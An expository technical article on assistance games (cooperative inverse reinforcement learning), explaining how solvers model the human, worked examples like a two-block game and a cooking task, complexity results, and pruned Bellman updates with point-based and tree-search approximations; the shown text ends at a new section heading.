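# How solvers for assistance games model the human, and what happens when real people differ

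## What an assistance game is and what its solution asks of the human

An assistance game is a mathematical model of two agents, a human and a robot, who share a goal that only the human knows. The robot receives the same reward as the human, so it has reason to help her, but it must infer the goal from her actions. "Robot" here means any artificial assistant, including software. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gave the model its standard form and its other common name, CIRL. Two years earlier, Alan Fern and colleagues had published a similar model in which the human is part of the robot's environment and has no strategy of her own.

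The longer name refers to inverse reinforcement learning, an older technique that infers what a person wants by watching her and assuming that she behaves optimally. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found two faults in using it to build a robot that assists people. The first is that a robot that adopts the goals it infers will try to get coffee for itself after watching someone make coffee. This is easily fixed by giving the robot the permanent objective of earning reward for her and letting it learn what her reward is. The second, deeper fault is that the technique treats whatever she does as the most efficient route to her goal, so it doesn't allow for actions meant to teach the robot. She would teach it more by showing it where the spare coffee is than by making coffee as efficiently as possible.

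When the human can teach the robot, the robot's best behaviour depends on how she acts, and her best behaviour depends on how the robot interprets her actions. Methods for computing the robot's best behaviour differ mainly in the model of the human they assume beforehand, and real people may not match that model.

### The definition

Formally, an assistance game is a tuple ⟨S, Aᴴ, Aᴿ, T, Θ, R, P₀, γ⟩. The right-hand column of the table shows what each element is in an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. In the example, a human who needs office supplies makes two items while the robot watches, and then the robot makes a much larger batch by itself.

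| Symbol | Meaning | Office supplies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| S | States of the world | How many paperclips and staples she owns, and which round it is |
| Aᴴ | The human's actions | Two paperclips, two staples, or one of each |
| Aᴿ | The robot's actions | 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each |
| T | Transitions: the probability of each next state, given the current state and both actions | The new items join the pile |
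| Θ | The possible values of the reward parameter θ | Any number from 0 to 1 |
| R | The shared reward, which depends on state, actions and θ | θ for each paperclip, 1 − θ for each staple |
| P₀ | The prior: the probability of each starting state and each θ | No items yet, every θ equally likely |
| γ | The discount factor, from 0 to 1, which shrinks later rewards | 1, so both rounds count in full |

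The game begins with a starting state and a θ drawn at random from P₀. The human sees θ and the robot does not, though both know P₀. At each step, both observe the state, act, see each other's action and receive the same reward, and then T determines the next state. In the 2016 version the two act simultaneously. In some later versions the human moves first and the robot responds. θ can be far more complex than a single number. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) uses a version set in the video game Minecraft, where θ is the complete plan of a house and there are over 10⁴⁰⁰ possible plans.

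A *policy* is a rule that determines a player's action, or the probability of each action, from what that player knows. Both players' policies can use everything that has happened so far, but only the human's can also use θ. One possible policy for the human in the office is to make two staples if θ is below 1/3, one staple and one paperclip if θ is between 1/3 and 2/3, and two paperclips if θ is above 2/3.

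The robot's *belief* is its probability distribution over θ. The robot updates it by Bayes' rule, multiplying the probability of each θ by the probability that a human with that θ would take the observed action, then rescaling so the probabilities sum to 1. If the robot knows the policy just described and sees the human make two staples, its belief becomes uniform between 0 and 1/3, with a mean of 1/6.

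A *best response* is the policy that earns the most reward against a fixed policy of the other player. With a mean of 1/6, the robot expects a reward of 75 from ninety staples, 50 from the mixed batch and 15 from ninety paperclips, so its best response to two staples is to make ninety more.

An *optimal pair* consists of a human policy h and a robot policy r that together give the highest value V(h, r), the expected discounted sum of the shared reward. The human's policy in such a pair can look odd if one ignores the robot. When θ = 0.49, for example, the human slightly prefers staples. Counting only the two items she makes herself, she would do best to make two staples, worth 1.02 to her, since one of each is worth 1.00. But the robot would respond to two staples by making ninety more, for a total of 46.92, and to one of each by making fifty of each, for a total of 51. Making one of each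 therefore loses her 0.02 on her own items but gives the robot information that raises the total by about 4. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculated that in the optimal pair she makes one of each for every θ between 41/92 and 51/92.

A *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP, is a planning problem in which a single agent acts without seeing the full state. A doctor who chooses treatments from test results faces one. A robot whose human follows a fixed policy also faces one, with θ in place of the disease and the human's actions in place of the test results. Finding the optimal pair of policies also reduces to a POMDP, but one that takes a lot of computation to solve.

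### The block game

A smaller game is handier for calculation. It comes from Lazarski and Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, where a human and a robot build one of two Tetris shapes. Two blocks already stand one on top of the other, and two remain. The human places one, either at the side or on top, and the robot sees this and places the other. Goal A needs both blocks at the side. Goal B needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. Each block that fits the goal earns 1 and each block that does not costs 1, which gives these payoffs:

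| Human, then robot | Reward if the goal is A | Reward if the goal is B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| side, side | 2 | 0 |
| side, top | 0 | 2 |
| top, side | 0 | 2 |
| top, top | −2 | 0 |

The prior probability of A is b, so B has probability 1 − b.

Consider first a *literal human*, who pursues her goal without a thought for what the robot will infer. If she wants A, she places her block at the side, the only sensible move. If she wants B, a builder working alone could start with either block, so she has no reason to prefer one, and Lazarski and Fisac have her choose each half the time. A block on top then proves that the goal is B. A block at the side proves nothing, because every human with goal A places it there and so does half of those with goal B. By Bayes' rule the probability of A after "side" is

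b / (b + (1 − b)/2) = 2b / (1 + b).

The robot's updated belief in A stays below 1 unless it was certain of A beforehand. Assuming a more careful human does not raise it, because the ambiguity comes from a tie between two equally good moves, not from her mistakes. The robot should add a second block at the side if this belief exceeds one half, which happens when b is above 1/3, and put a block on top if it is lower. Suppose b is 0.1 and the human wants A. If she places her block at the side, the robot's belief in A rises only to 0.18, and it puts the last block on top, which completes B. If she places her block on top instead, the robot becomes certain of B and completes it with a block at the side. Lazarski and Fisac call such a robot incorrigible in the short term, because no move open to her can stop it from building the wrong shape.

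The optimal pair avoids this without losing any reward. The human places her block at the side for A and on top for B, and the robot answers "side" to both. The reward is 2 whichever goal she has and whatever b is. No other pair achieves this. Goal A gives a reward of 2 only when both play "side", so the robot must answer "side" with "side", and a human with goal B must then start on top. The robot in this pair makes the same move every time, so it doesn't need to see what the human did. The human alone matches the structure to the goal, and she can do so only if she can count on the robot's reply.

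How strongly a block at the side supports goal A thus depends on the human who places it. Let q be the probability that a human with goal B places her block at the side. After "side", the robot's belief in A is b / (b + (1 − b)q). For the literal human, q is one half, so the move is weak evidence. In the optimal pair, q is zero and the belief rises to 1. If the human always began at the side out of habit, q would be 1 and the robot would learn nothing. To interpret the move, the robot has to know what she would have done with a different goal, which it cannot observe in a single round.

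### Four questions to put to any solver

A solver, meaning any method that computes the robot's policy, needs a value for q, and in larger games it needs a great many such values. The robot's *human model* is its assumption about how her actions depend on θ, the state and the robot. Four questions identify most of the assumptions in a given model.

Many solvers allow for the human's mistakes by modeling her as *Boltzmann-rational*, which means she picks each action with probability proportional to exp(β × its value). At β = 0 she acts at random, and as β grows she gets closer to always choosing the best action. In the block game, this means she sometimes puts a block on top when she wants A, so putting a block there no longer proves that she wants B.

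The office worker with θ = 0.49 makes one of each only if she looks ahead and counts the robot's batch as well as her own two items. Sources that describe a human acting as though alone differ on how far ahead she looks. The expert demonstrator in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' paper maximises the immediate reward of her turn. The corresponding human in Lazarski and Fisac's paper plans to the end of the task, but as if she had to finish it by herself.

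**Does the human know the robot's policy?** Foresight helps the office worker only if she can predict that making one of each will lead the robot to make fifty of each. In the block game, a human with goal B has a clear reason to start on top if she knows that the robot always replies "side". If she doesn't know this, she might as well choose at random. Papers on solvers sometimes settle this question with little discussion. In the 2016 result on optimal pairs, the human's policy depends on the state, on θ and on the robot's current belief, so she must be able to follow what the robot has inferred. Laidlaw and colleagues let her act on the state and θ alone. They cite the 2016 paper for the claim that this loses nothing, although the policy in that paper's result also depends on the robot's belief.

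**The robot's model of the human.** The robot needs a model of how the human acts to update its belief about her objective from what she does. Laidlaw and colleagues give two main reasons why assistance games had stayed confined to toy problems: the need for an accurate model of the human and the difficulty of planning under uncertainty. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, warn that designers who turned to learning from people because the right objective was so hard to specify may end up having to specify the right model of the human, which is equally hard.

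The optimal pair requires a yes to all four questions, but for a given solver the answer may be yes to some and no to others. In particular, a robot may have an excellent model of a human who has no idea what the robot will do.

All four depend on an assumption in the definition itself, that the human knows θ. *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives an example in which she does not. Each day a person drinks tea or coffee. One is worth 1 to her and the other 0, but she doesn't yet know which, and she loses 0.1 whenever she makes the drink herself. If a robot watches what she makes on the first day and serves her that drink every day afterwards, she gets an average of 0.5 a day, because her first choice was a guess. Without the robot, she would soon learn which drink she likes and get 0.9 a day. The best robot serves her a drink on the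 first day so that she can find out whether she likes it, then lets her make her own on the second day and observes her choice. From the third day on, it serves her that drink and she gets the full 1.

### Splitting the shortfall

When a robot and a real person together earn less than the optimal pair, the cause may be her behaviour or the robot's false picture of it. Write M for the value of the optimal pair, h for the policy the human actually follows, r for the robot's actual policy, and BR(h) for the robot's best response to h. Then

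M − V(h, r) = [M − V(h, BR(h))] + [V(h, BR(h)) − V(h, r)].

The first bracket is the reward that no robot can obtain while she acts as she does, however well it understands her. The second is the *misspecification loss*, the further reward lost because the robot has the wrong model of her. Neither bracket can be negative, because M is the highest value any pair can reach, and a best response to h by definition earns at least as much with her as any other robot policy. Milli and Dragan base their analysis on the second of these inequalities.

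In the block game M is 2. With the literal human and b = 0.1, a robot that has the right model of her answers "side" with "top" and "top" with "side". It earns 2 when the goal is B and 0 when it is A, or 1.8 on average. The shortfall of 0.2 lies entirely in the first bracket. If the robot instead expects the human of the optimal pair, it always answers "side". It then earns 2 under A. Under B it earns 2 when she starts on top and 0 when she starts at the side. The average is 1.1, so the shortfall is 0.9, which is the same 0.2 plus a misspecification loss of 0.7.

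For any b below 1/3, the two bracketed terms equal 2b and 1 − 3b. When b is 1/3 or more, the misspecification loss is zero. The robot is still just as mistaken about her, but a wrong human model causes a loss only if it changes what the robot does, and always answering "side" is now the best response to the literal human too.

The formula attributes the whole second bracket to the human model, which is fair only if the robot plans well with the model it has. Laidlaw and colleagues trained assistants with PPO, a standard learning algorithm, and tested them with the same human model used in training. The basic version placed about 0% of the blocks in the goal house, while an assistant trained with their own algorithm and the same human model placed 27%. Since the human model was correct in both cases, the gap comes from planning. The formula also keeps h fixed when the robot changes, but a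 person who knows which robot she has may well behave differently with a new one. Finally, the first bracket is not always the human's fault. With b below 1/3 and a robot that answers "side" with "top", a human gets 0 if she wants A and 2 if she wants B, whatever she does. The literal human is therefore already doing as well as anyone could with that robot, and no other robot would do better with her.

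### Why computing the pair does not solve the game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2016) cautioned that computing an optimal policy pair is not the same as solving the game. The pair shows the best that the human and the robot could do if they coordinated perfectly before the human learned θ. That assumes someone can program both players, which they call "clearly infeasible in reality", so two independent actors have to arrive at matching policies some other way. They cite Boutilier's *Sequential Optimality and Coordination in Multiagent Systems* (1999), which points out that coordination problems make even the value of a situation hard to determine, because it depends on whether the agents will manage to coordinate once they are in it. Boutilier's remedy was to have the agents treat the state of their coordination as part of the state of the world when they plan.

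A footnote in the 2016 paper links the problem to games with several optimal pairs and leaves it to future work. But players can also miss the optimal pair in the block game, which has only one. When b is below 1/3, the literal human and the robot that models her correctly are best responses to each other. Neither can gain by changing alone, so they keep getting 2 − 2b when they could get 2.

Hadfield-Menell proved in his 2021 dissertation that this can happen in assistance games generally, using an example that also shows the second difficulty, rival conventions. The human is equally likely to be one of two kinds, which differ only in that one likes lava exactly as much as the other dislikes it. She first demonstrates a route on a map where lava doesn't matter and several routes are equally good. The robot must then choose between a map with lava and a map without. If she picks her route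 at random, the robot learns nothing about lava and also chooses at random, and neither can do better by changing strategy alone. If both take one route to mean that she likes lava and another to mean that she dislikes it, the robot chooses correctly every time. The reverse code works equally well, but if she uses one code and the robot uses the other, the robot chooses the wrong map every time, even though each is following a policy from an optimal pair.

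The problem set aside in 2016 has since become a research subject of its own. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study a game with the same order of moves as the block game. The game is repeated over many rounds, and θ may change between rounds. The human and the assistant each run a learning algorithm, and success is measured by how far their total reward falls short of a fixed fraction of what the best pair of policies in hindsight would have earned.

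## Computing the best pair of policies

The optimal pair is hard to find because there are so many possible pairs. A policy assigns an action to every history, meaning every sequence of states and actions that a player might have seen. If each step can turn out in two ways, ten steps produce 1,024 histories, and a player with two actions has 2¹⁰²⁴ ways to assign actions to them. Exact methods for assistance games avoid most of this search by using the fact that the human and the robot see the same things except for θ.

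### When both agents have private information

Two agents who share a reward but observe different things face a *decentralized POMDP*, or Dec-POMDP. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, proved that finding the best joint policy for two or more agents is NEXP-complete. It is therefore among the hardest problems for which a computer could check a proposed solution in exponential time. No algorithm can solve every Dec-POMDP in polynomial time, and Bernstein and colleagues expect any exact algorithm to need doubly exponential time in the worst case. A POMDP with one agent is PSPACE-complete, and exact algorithms need only exponential time to solve it over a limited number of steps.

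The proof shows where the difficulty comes from. It uses a problem in which a huge floor must be tiled under rules about which tiles may lie next to each other. Two agents are each given one square and name a tile for it, without knowing the other's square. They lose a point if their answers break the rules, for instance by naming different tiles for the same square. To be sure of never losing a point, they must agree beforehand on a tiling of the whole floor, which has exponentially more squares than the game has states. A perfect joint policy is therefore a solution to the tiling problem, which is NEXP-complete. An agent can't choose its tile by considering only its own square, because the tile has to fit the other agent's answer for every square the other might have been given.

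*Risk-seeking conservative policy iteration with agent-state based policies for Dec-POMDPs* (2026) points out that approximate solutions are also hard to find in general. For repeated assistance games, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee more than a share 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the best pair's long-run reward unless the complexity classes RP and NP are equal. The 2026 paper also notes that methods based on information common to all the agents work only where such information exists, but assistance games have plenty of it.

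### The coordinator

One natural approach is to fix one player's policy, compute the other's best response, then swap roles and repeat until neither policy changes. Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis (2012), in *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing*, call the result person-by-person optimal and warn that it generally isn't the best pair overall. In the block game with b below 1/3, for example, the procedure would stop at the literal human and the robot that models her correctly, instead of the optimal pair.

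Nayyar and colleagues instead imagine a coordinator who sees only the information all the players share. The coordinator gives each player a *prescription*, a rule that assigns an action to each thing the player might privately know. The player looks up her private information in the rule and takes the assigned action. The coordinator doesn't choose actions directly because the right action may depend on something only one player knows.

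Their smallest example has two players who each see one shared bit and one private bit, then choose between two actions. A player can see four combinations of bits, so she has 2⁴ = 16 strategies, and there are 256 pairs of strategies. The coordinator sees the shared bit and, for each of its two values, picks a rule for each player that maps her private bit to an action. Each player has four possible rules, so there are 16 pairs of rules for each value. The coordinator can treat the two values separately, so it has to evaluate only 16 + 16 = 32 pairs.

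Nobody has to play the coordinator, because its choices depend only on common information and each player can work out the prescriptions alone, as long as both have agreed on the coordinator's strategy in advance. Nayyar and colleagues use this to prove that any joint strategy of the original players corresponds to a coordinator strategy with the same expected cost, and vice versa. The coordinator is a single decision-maker that lacks some information, so its problem is a POMDP.

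In a general Dec-POMDP, this POMDP can be enormous, because its hidden state must include everything that each player alone has seen so far. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues noticed that an assistance game has only one private fact, θ, which the human learns at the start and which never changes. The coordinator's POMDP therefore has |S|·|Θ| hidden states, one for each pair of a world state and a value of θ, and the coordinator's belief is the robot's belief about θ. So there is an optimal pair of policies in which the robot's action depends only on the current state and its belief, and the human's action depends only on those and θ.

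### How many actions the coordinator has

The reduction makes the state space manageable, but much of the difficulty now comes from the number of actions. The robot has no private information, so its prescription is a plain action. The human's prescription is a *decision rule*, which assigns an action to every value of θ. With |Aᴴ| actions available for each of |Θ| values, there are |Aᴴ|^|Θ| decision rules, so the coordinator chooses from |Aᴴ|^|Θ|·|Aᴿ| combinations of a decision rule and a robot action at every step.

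In the block game, the human has two moves and two possible goals, which gives four decision rules: side for both goals, top for both, side for A and top for B, or the reverse. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) gives a larger example, in which a human and a robot cook a meal together. At each step, each of them prepares one unit of bread, meat or tomatoes, or does nothing. The human wants either a sandwich (two bread, one meat) or tomato soup (one bread, one meat, two tomatoes), and only she knows which. They earn 1 for the right meal and 0 otherwise. She has 4² = 16 decision rules, which together with the robot's four actions make 64 combinations. With six recipes, there would be 16,384 combinations. The office worker has three actions, so even a coarse grid of 100 values of θ gives 3¹⁰⁰ decision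 rules, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷.

Once the coordinator has issued a decision rule, the belief is easy to update. The robot sees the human's action, discards every θ to which the rule assigns a different action, and rescales the remaining probabilities so they sum to one.

This step also introduces the assumption about the human. The coordinator picks the human's decision rule in the same way as it picks the robot's action, and the calculation assumes that she follows that rule. She therefore has to act optimally for the team, and she has to follow the same convention as the robot, since there may be more than one, as *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017) notes. If she does something that the rule doesn't prescribe for any value of θ, the robot discards every θ and its belief becomes undefined. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues still thought that the computed pairs might help in training people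 to be better teachers.

### Removing the decision rules from the search

Malik and colleagues found that the solver doesn't have to search through the decision rules, because of how exact POMDP solvers build a policy.

Such a solver works with *conditional plans*. A conditional plan σ = (aᴿ, v) consists of the robot's current action aᴿ and a function v that maps what the robot observes to the plan it follows next. In an assistance game, the robot observes the human's action aᴴ, so it continues with the plan v(aᴴ). In the kitchen, one plan is to prepare meat now, then prepare bread if the human has just prepared bread, or tomatoes if she has just prepared tomatoes.

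Each plan has an *α-vector*, a list of the plan's expected rewards with one entry α_σ(s, θ) for every state s and every θ. The robot doesn't know θ, so it averages each plan's entries using its belief, and the best plan has the highest average. The solver starts with the last step, where plans are trivial, and works backwards. At each step it builds longer plans from shorter ones and computes their α-vectors from those it already has. This computation is called a *Bellman update*, or backup.

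To do a backup, the solver needs to know how likely the human is to take each action. If she followed a fixed policy, it could look this up. But here her behaviour depends on what the robot will do later, which seems to be exactly what the solver hasn't worked out yet. The observation by Malik and colleagues is that the solver *has* worked it out. It evaluates one candidate plan at a time, and the candidate specifies the robot's reply to everything she might do. The value to her of each action, her *Q-value*, follows directly:

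Q(s, θ, aᴴ; σ) = Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ) · α_v(aᴴ)(s′, θ).

In words, she considers each state s′ that her action might lead to and looks up how much the robot's continuation plan would earn from there, given what she wants. She can do this because she knows θ. An optimal human takes the action with the highest Q-value, so the α-vector of the candidate plan is

α_σ(s, θ) = R(s, θ) + γ · max over aᴴ of Q(s, θ, aᴴ; σ).

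This is the pruned update. To see why it loses nothing, hold the robot's plan fixed and let b(θ) be its belief. What the human does when she wants soup has no effect on what the pair earns when she wants a sandwich. The best decision rule δ can therefore be put together one θ at a time:

max over δ of Σ_θ b(θ) · Q(θ, δ(θ)) = Σ_θ b(θ) · max over a of Q(θ, a).

Computing the left side means searching over |Aᴴ|^|Θ| decision rules. The right side requires only |Aᴴ|·|Θ| Q-values, or 300 for the office worker on her grid of 100. The solver still has to search over the robot's plans, because the robot must choose one plan for all values of θ.

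Malik and colleagues prove that value iteration with this update finds an optimal policy and reduces the time and memory each step takes by a factor of |Aᴴ|^|Θ|. The solver can take a maximum over the human's actions instead of searching over her decision rules only because it assumes that she knows the plan σ, computes her Q-values from it correctly and picks the action with the highest value.

### One backup by hand

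The block game is small enough to do this on paper. The robot acts only after the human has placed her block, so each of its four plans consists of one reply to "side" and one reply to "top". The game's payoffs give the human's Q-values, and the largest Q-value for each goal goes into the α-vector.

| Reply to "side" | Reply to "top" | Her Q-values if she wants A | Her Q-values if she wants B | α-vector (A, B) |
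| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| side | side | side 2, top 0 | side 0, top 2 | (2, 2) |
| side | top | side 2, top −2 | side 0, top 0 | (2, 0) |
| top | side | side 0, top 0 | side 2, top 2 | (0, 2) |
| top | top | side 0, top −2 | side 2, top 0 | (0, 2) |

With b as the prior probability of A, the plans are worth 2, 2b, 2(1 − b) and 2(1 − b). Always replying "side" is at least as good as any other plan at every b, and her best actions against it are "side" for A and "top" for B. That plan and those actions form the optimal pair, and the backup produced her half as a by-product. A solver using the coordinator's actions would have had to evaluate all sixteen combinations of the four plans and her four decision rules. The pruned update evaluated four, which is fewer by a factor of 2², as the theorem predicts.

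The table also shows what happens if the human differs from the one assumed. The α-vector (2, 2) includes a 2 for goal B because she is supposed to start on top. The literal human starts there only half the time, so with her the entry should be 1. A solver that uses the maximum can't detect this error because it doesn't evaluate what happens when she picks the move with the lower Q-value, or when she is indifferent between moves because she hasn't considered the robot.

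### A human who makes mistakes

Malik and colleagues also give a generalized update, which replaces the maximum with any rule π_H that turns her Q-values into action probabilities:

α_σ(s, θ) = R(s, θ) + γ · Σ_aᴴ π_H(aᴴ | Q) · Q(s, θ, aᴴ; σ).

The human may be Boltzmann-rational, for example, or she may usually take the best action but pick at random with some small probability. The method takes no more computation than the pruned update. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* had already allowed for a Boltzmann-rational human, and the newer method also allows other rules for choosing actions.

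Allowing for mistakes also makes the solver plan for actions that an optimal human would never take. If the solver models the human as perfectly optimal, the robot's replies to those actions don't affect the plan's value, so the solver may choose poor ones. A Boltzmann-rational human takes every action with nonzero probability, so every reply affects the plan's value and the robot's belief stays well defined whatever she does.

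The update allows the human to make mistakes when choosing among her options, but it still assumes she knows exactly how the robot will respond, because her Q-values include the robot's future plan and her mistakes enter only after those values are computed. A careful person who has never seen this robot, and so can't predict its replies, violates this assumption more seriously than a careless person who knows it well. The robot must also know π_H, including the value of β. Malik and colleagues ran some tests of cases where these assumptions fail, with simulated humans who didn't match the robot's model and with twelve volunteers.

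The block game shows how much the forecast matters. With β = 1, the four plans earn the following on average:

| Reply to "side" | Reply to "top" | If she wants A | If she wants B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| side | side | 1.76 | 1.76 |
| side | top | 1.93 | 0 |
| top | side | 0 | 2 |
| top | top | −0.24 | 1.76 |

Always replying "side" is still best for priors from b = 0.12 to b = 0.91. Below 0.12, she almost certainly wants B, so the robot does better with the third plan, which protects her from her mistakes by completing B whatever she does.

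Above 0.91, the best plan is for the robot to copy her, so it answers a block on top with another block on top. This is the worse reply under *both* goals. It earns −2 instead of 0 if she wants A, and 0 instead of 2 if she wants B. It helps only as a threat. If she wants A, putting her block on top now reduces the reward by 4 instead of 2, which lowers the probability that she does so by mistake from 12% to less than 2%. The threat works only if she knows about it and believes that the robot will carry it out. A robot that made a new plan after seeing her block on top would put its own block at the side, so the threat would have no effect on a human who foresaw this.

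No designer would want this behaviour, but it follows from the assumption that she predicts the robot correctly. It also creates a problem for a solver that saves time by discarding any reply that is worse under every goal, given the blocks already placed. This shortcut is safe with an optimal human, since a better reply can only improve her best option, but with a Boltzmann-rational human it can discard part of the best plan, as it does here. The proof of optimality by Malik and colleagues assumes that the human picks her best option, so it doesn't automatically carry over to a human who errs.

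### From exact to approximate solutions

Malik and colleagues measured how much time the pruned update saves by running exact value iteration with and without it on the cooking task, using two ingredients and a growing number of recipes. Each player has three actions, one for each ingredient and one for doing nothing.

| Recipes | Combinations per step for the coordinator | Standard update (seconds) | Pruned update (seconds) |
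| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 27 | 4.448 | 0.071 |
| 3 | 81 | 394.5 | 0.111 |
| 4 | 243 | out of memory | 0.158 |
| 5 | 729 | out of memory | 0.219 |
| 6 | 2,187 | out of memory | 0.307 |

For three recipes, the pruned update is about 3,500 times faster, far more than the factor of 3³ = 27 that the theorem gives for a single step, because the savings compound over successive steps. An exact backup can turn a set of |Γ| plans into as many as |A|·|Γ|^|Z|, where |A| is the number of actions and |Z| the number of possible observations (Pineau, Gordon and Thrun, 2011, *Anytime Point-Based Approximations for Large POMDPs*). Here |Z| is 3, because the robot observes one of three human actions. Starting from a single trivial plan, the coordinator's version produces 81 plans after one backup and 81⁴, or about 43 million, after two. The pruned update produces 3 and then 81. These are upper limits,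 since solvers discard many plans as they go, but they make it unsurprising that the standard method used up 16 gigabytes of memory at four recipes.

The pruned update shrinks |A| in the formula from |Aᴴ|^|Θ|·|Aᴿ| to |Aᴿ|, but |Z|, which is in the exponent, is still the number of human actions. Adding recipes should therefore take little extra computation, while adding ingredients should take a lot. Malik and colleagues did find that both methods scaled much worse with ingredients than with recipes. With three ingredients, the standard method did not finish within two hours. The pruned method took five seconds, up from a fraction of a second with two ingredients.

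The problem remains hard in general because solving the coordinator's POMDP is PSPACE-complete. But as *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* observes, a POMDP-like backup lets designers of assistance solvers use approximate POMDP planning methods developed over decades. Malik and colleagues adapted two of them.

**Point-based value iteration** (PBVI), developed by Pineau and colleagues, keeps a finite set of beliefs and stores only the best α-vector at each one, rather than finding the best plan for every possible belief. This limits the number of plans, so each round of backups takes polynomial time. PBVI then simulates the robot's next steps to find new beliefs the robot might reach, adds those farthest from the beliefs already in the set, and repeats. The adapted version does the same but computes the human's action probabilities from her Q-values during each backup.

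Pineau and colleagues prove that the error in the value is at most (R_max − R_min)·δ / (1 − γ)², where R_max and R_min are the largest and smallest rewards and δ is the greatest distance from any reachable belief to the nearest stored belief. This bound gives little assurance in practice. With γ = 0.95 and rewards between 0 and 1, it is 400δ, so guaranteeing an error of at most 0.1 would require a stored belief within 0.00025 of every reachable one.

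Malik and colleagues state the same bound for their version, including for humans who make mistakes, but for those humans their proof seems to need an extra condition, because it relies on backups shrinking the error in the values of later plans. Taking a maximum never enlarges such errors. If each Q-value is off by at most 0.1, the maximum is too. A Boltzmann average, however, can enlarge them. With β = 1, the average of the Q-values 2 and 0 is 1.76, but the average of 2.1 and −0.1 is 1.88, so errors of 0.1 in the Q-values become an error of 0.12 in the average. Strong enough discounting would still shrink the errors, but γ = 0.95 isn't enough in this example. *An Alternative Softmax Operator for Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives an example in which a learner that repeatedly applies such averages has two different stable solutions, and some updates move its estimates farther from them.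 In a game with a fixed last step, the solver always returns an answer because it stops after finitely many backups, but the errors may build up over a long horizon.

In the experiment, both versions of PBVI had one hour. With three or four ingredients, both reached the maximum value of 0.9025, which is 0.95², consistent with a reward of 1 discounted over two steps. The standard version found a policy worth 0 with five ingredients, while the adapted version still reached the maximum with five, six and seven. When Malik and colleagues instead raised the number of recipes to four, the adapted version reached 0.679 and the standard one 0.451. If the maximum was again 0.9025, the team made the right meal half the time with the standard robot and about three quarters of the time with the adapted one.

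**Tree search.** *Monte-Carlo Planning in Large POMDPs*, by Silver and Veness, introduced POMCP, which uses simulation instead of computing α-vectors. Before each move, it simulates many possible futures from the current situation. Each simulation draws a hidden state from the robot's belief and follows actions and observations down a tree of possible histories. The average reward at each branch becomes its estimated value. The search favours branches that have done well but gives a bonus to those it has rarely tried. Since POMCP needs only a simulator of the game, it can handle very large state spaces. Silver and Veness used it on a version of Pac-Man with about 10⁵⁶ states. Large numbers of actions are harder to handle, because every action adds a branch at every level of the tree. The coordinator's POMDP is close to the worst case for POMCP, because it has a modest number of states but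 an exponential number of actions.

The adapted version branches only on the robot's own actions and the human's replies. For every history, it keeps a running estimate of how much reward each human action has led to under each θ. When a simulation draws "soup" as the hidden goal, it picks the human's action by applying π_H to the soup estimates, with the same kind of bonus for rarely tried actions. The simulated human acts on poor estimates at first, but these improve along with the robot's. Malik and colleagues prove that, with suitable exploration, the estimated value of a history converges to the optimal one and its average error shrinks in proportion to log N / N, where N is the number of visits to that history. This gives little indication of how good the plan is after any particular number of simulations, so the experiments matter more here.

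Each method ran 30,000 simulations, and the comparison also included FV-POMCP, a variant designed for teams whose members can all see what the others do. With two recipes, the adapted method did best throughout. Standard POMCP did poorly with more than four ingredients, FV-POMCP handled somewhat larger games but gave erratic results, and only the adapted method solved the games with six and seven ingredients. With four recipes and four ingredients, the average values were 0.631 for the adapted method, 0.511 for FV-POMCP and 0.429 for POMCP. The reported spreads, between 0.12 and 0.22, are wide enough to overlap, so this result is weaker evidence for the adapted method than its success in the larger games. The adapted method also converged fastest in a run of 500,000 simulations with six ingredients.

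A second test used a version of RockSample, a standard planning problem about a rover on Mars. The human knows which rocks are scientifically valuable but can steer the rover for only part of the day. The rest of the time, the rover acts on its own. On a five-by-five grid with four rocks, both other methods ran out of memory when the rover could take more than one step per turn. The adapted method found the optimal policy for two steps each within two hours.

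### What the computed pairs do

Because they could solve larger games, Malik and colleagues could examine how an optimal pair of policies behaves in them. In the kitchen with two recipes, the robot begins with meat, which both meals need. If the human wants soup, she starts on the tomatoes. If she wants a sandwich, she does nothing. Waiting would be a poor move for someone cooking alone, but here the robot can infer from it that she doesn't want soup, because otherwise she would be chopping tomatoes. The team may also have a move to spare. If each player has two moves, as in the version the volunteers played, they have four in total, and a sandwich needs only three ingredients.

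Malik and colleagues compared these pairs with a literal human and a robot that responds optimally to her. Such a human picks at random among the ingredients that suit her recipe, and since bread suits both, the robot often remains unsure after her first move. With three ingredients and various numbers of recipes, this pair failed to make the right meal up to half the time, while the optimal pair always succeeded. The optimal pair's success depends on a code in which doing nothing means "sandwich", and a person who hasn't seen the solver's output would have to work out the code for herself.

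Computation also remains a limit. Removing the decision rules doesn't shrink the α-vectors. Each still has an entry for every combination of state and θ, which is too many in a game with as many possible goals as the Minecraft one. Tree search avoids storing those vectors, but it still has to try enough goals and human actions to estimate the human's Q-values. Eight years after the pruned update, Lazarski and Fisac still consider this kind of planning over beliefs too slow for a robot to do while working with someone.

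## Stopping the mutual reasoning after a few levels

A robot can consider only why the human made her latest move, instead of planning over everything it might later believe, but this reasoning has no natural end. In the block game, how strongly a block at the side suggests goal A depends on q, the probability that a human with goal B would also put her block there. If she takes the robot into account, q depends on what she expects the robot to infer from the move, which depends on the value of q she thinks the robot assumes. The robot therefore needs a belief about what she believes it believes, and so on. The coordinator avoids this regress by fixing both policies in advance, but a person who has just met a robot hasn't agreed on policies with it.

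### A fixed point between teacher and learner

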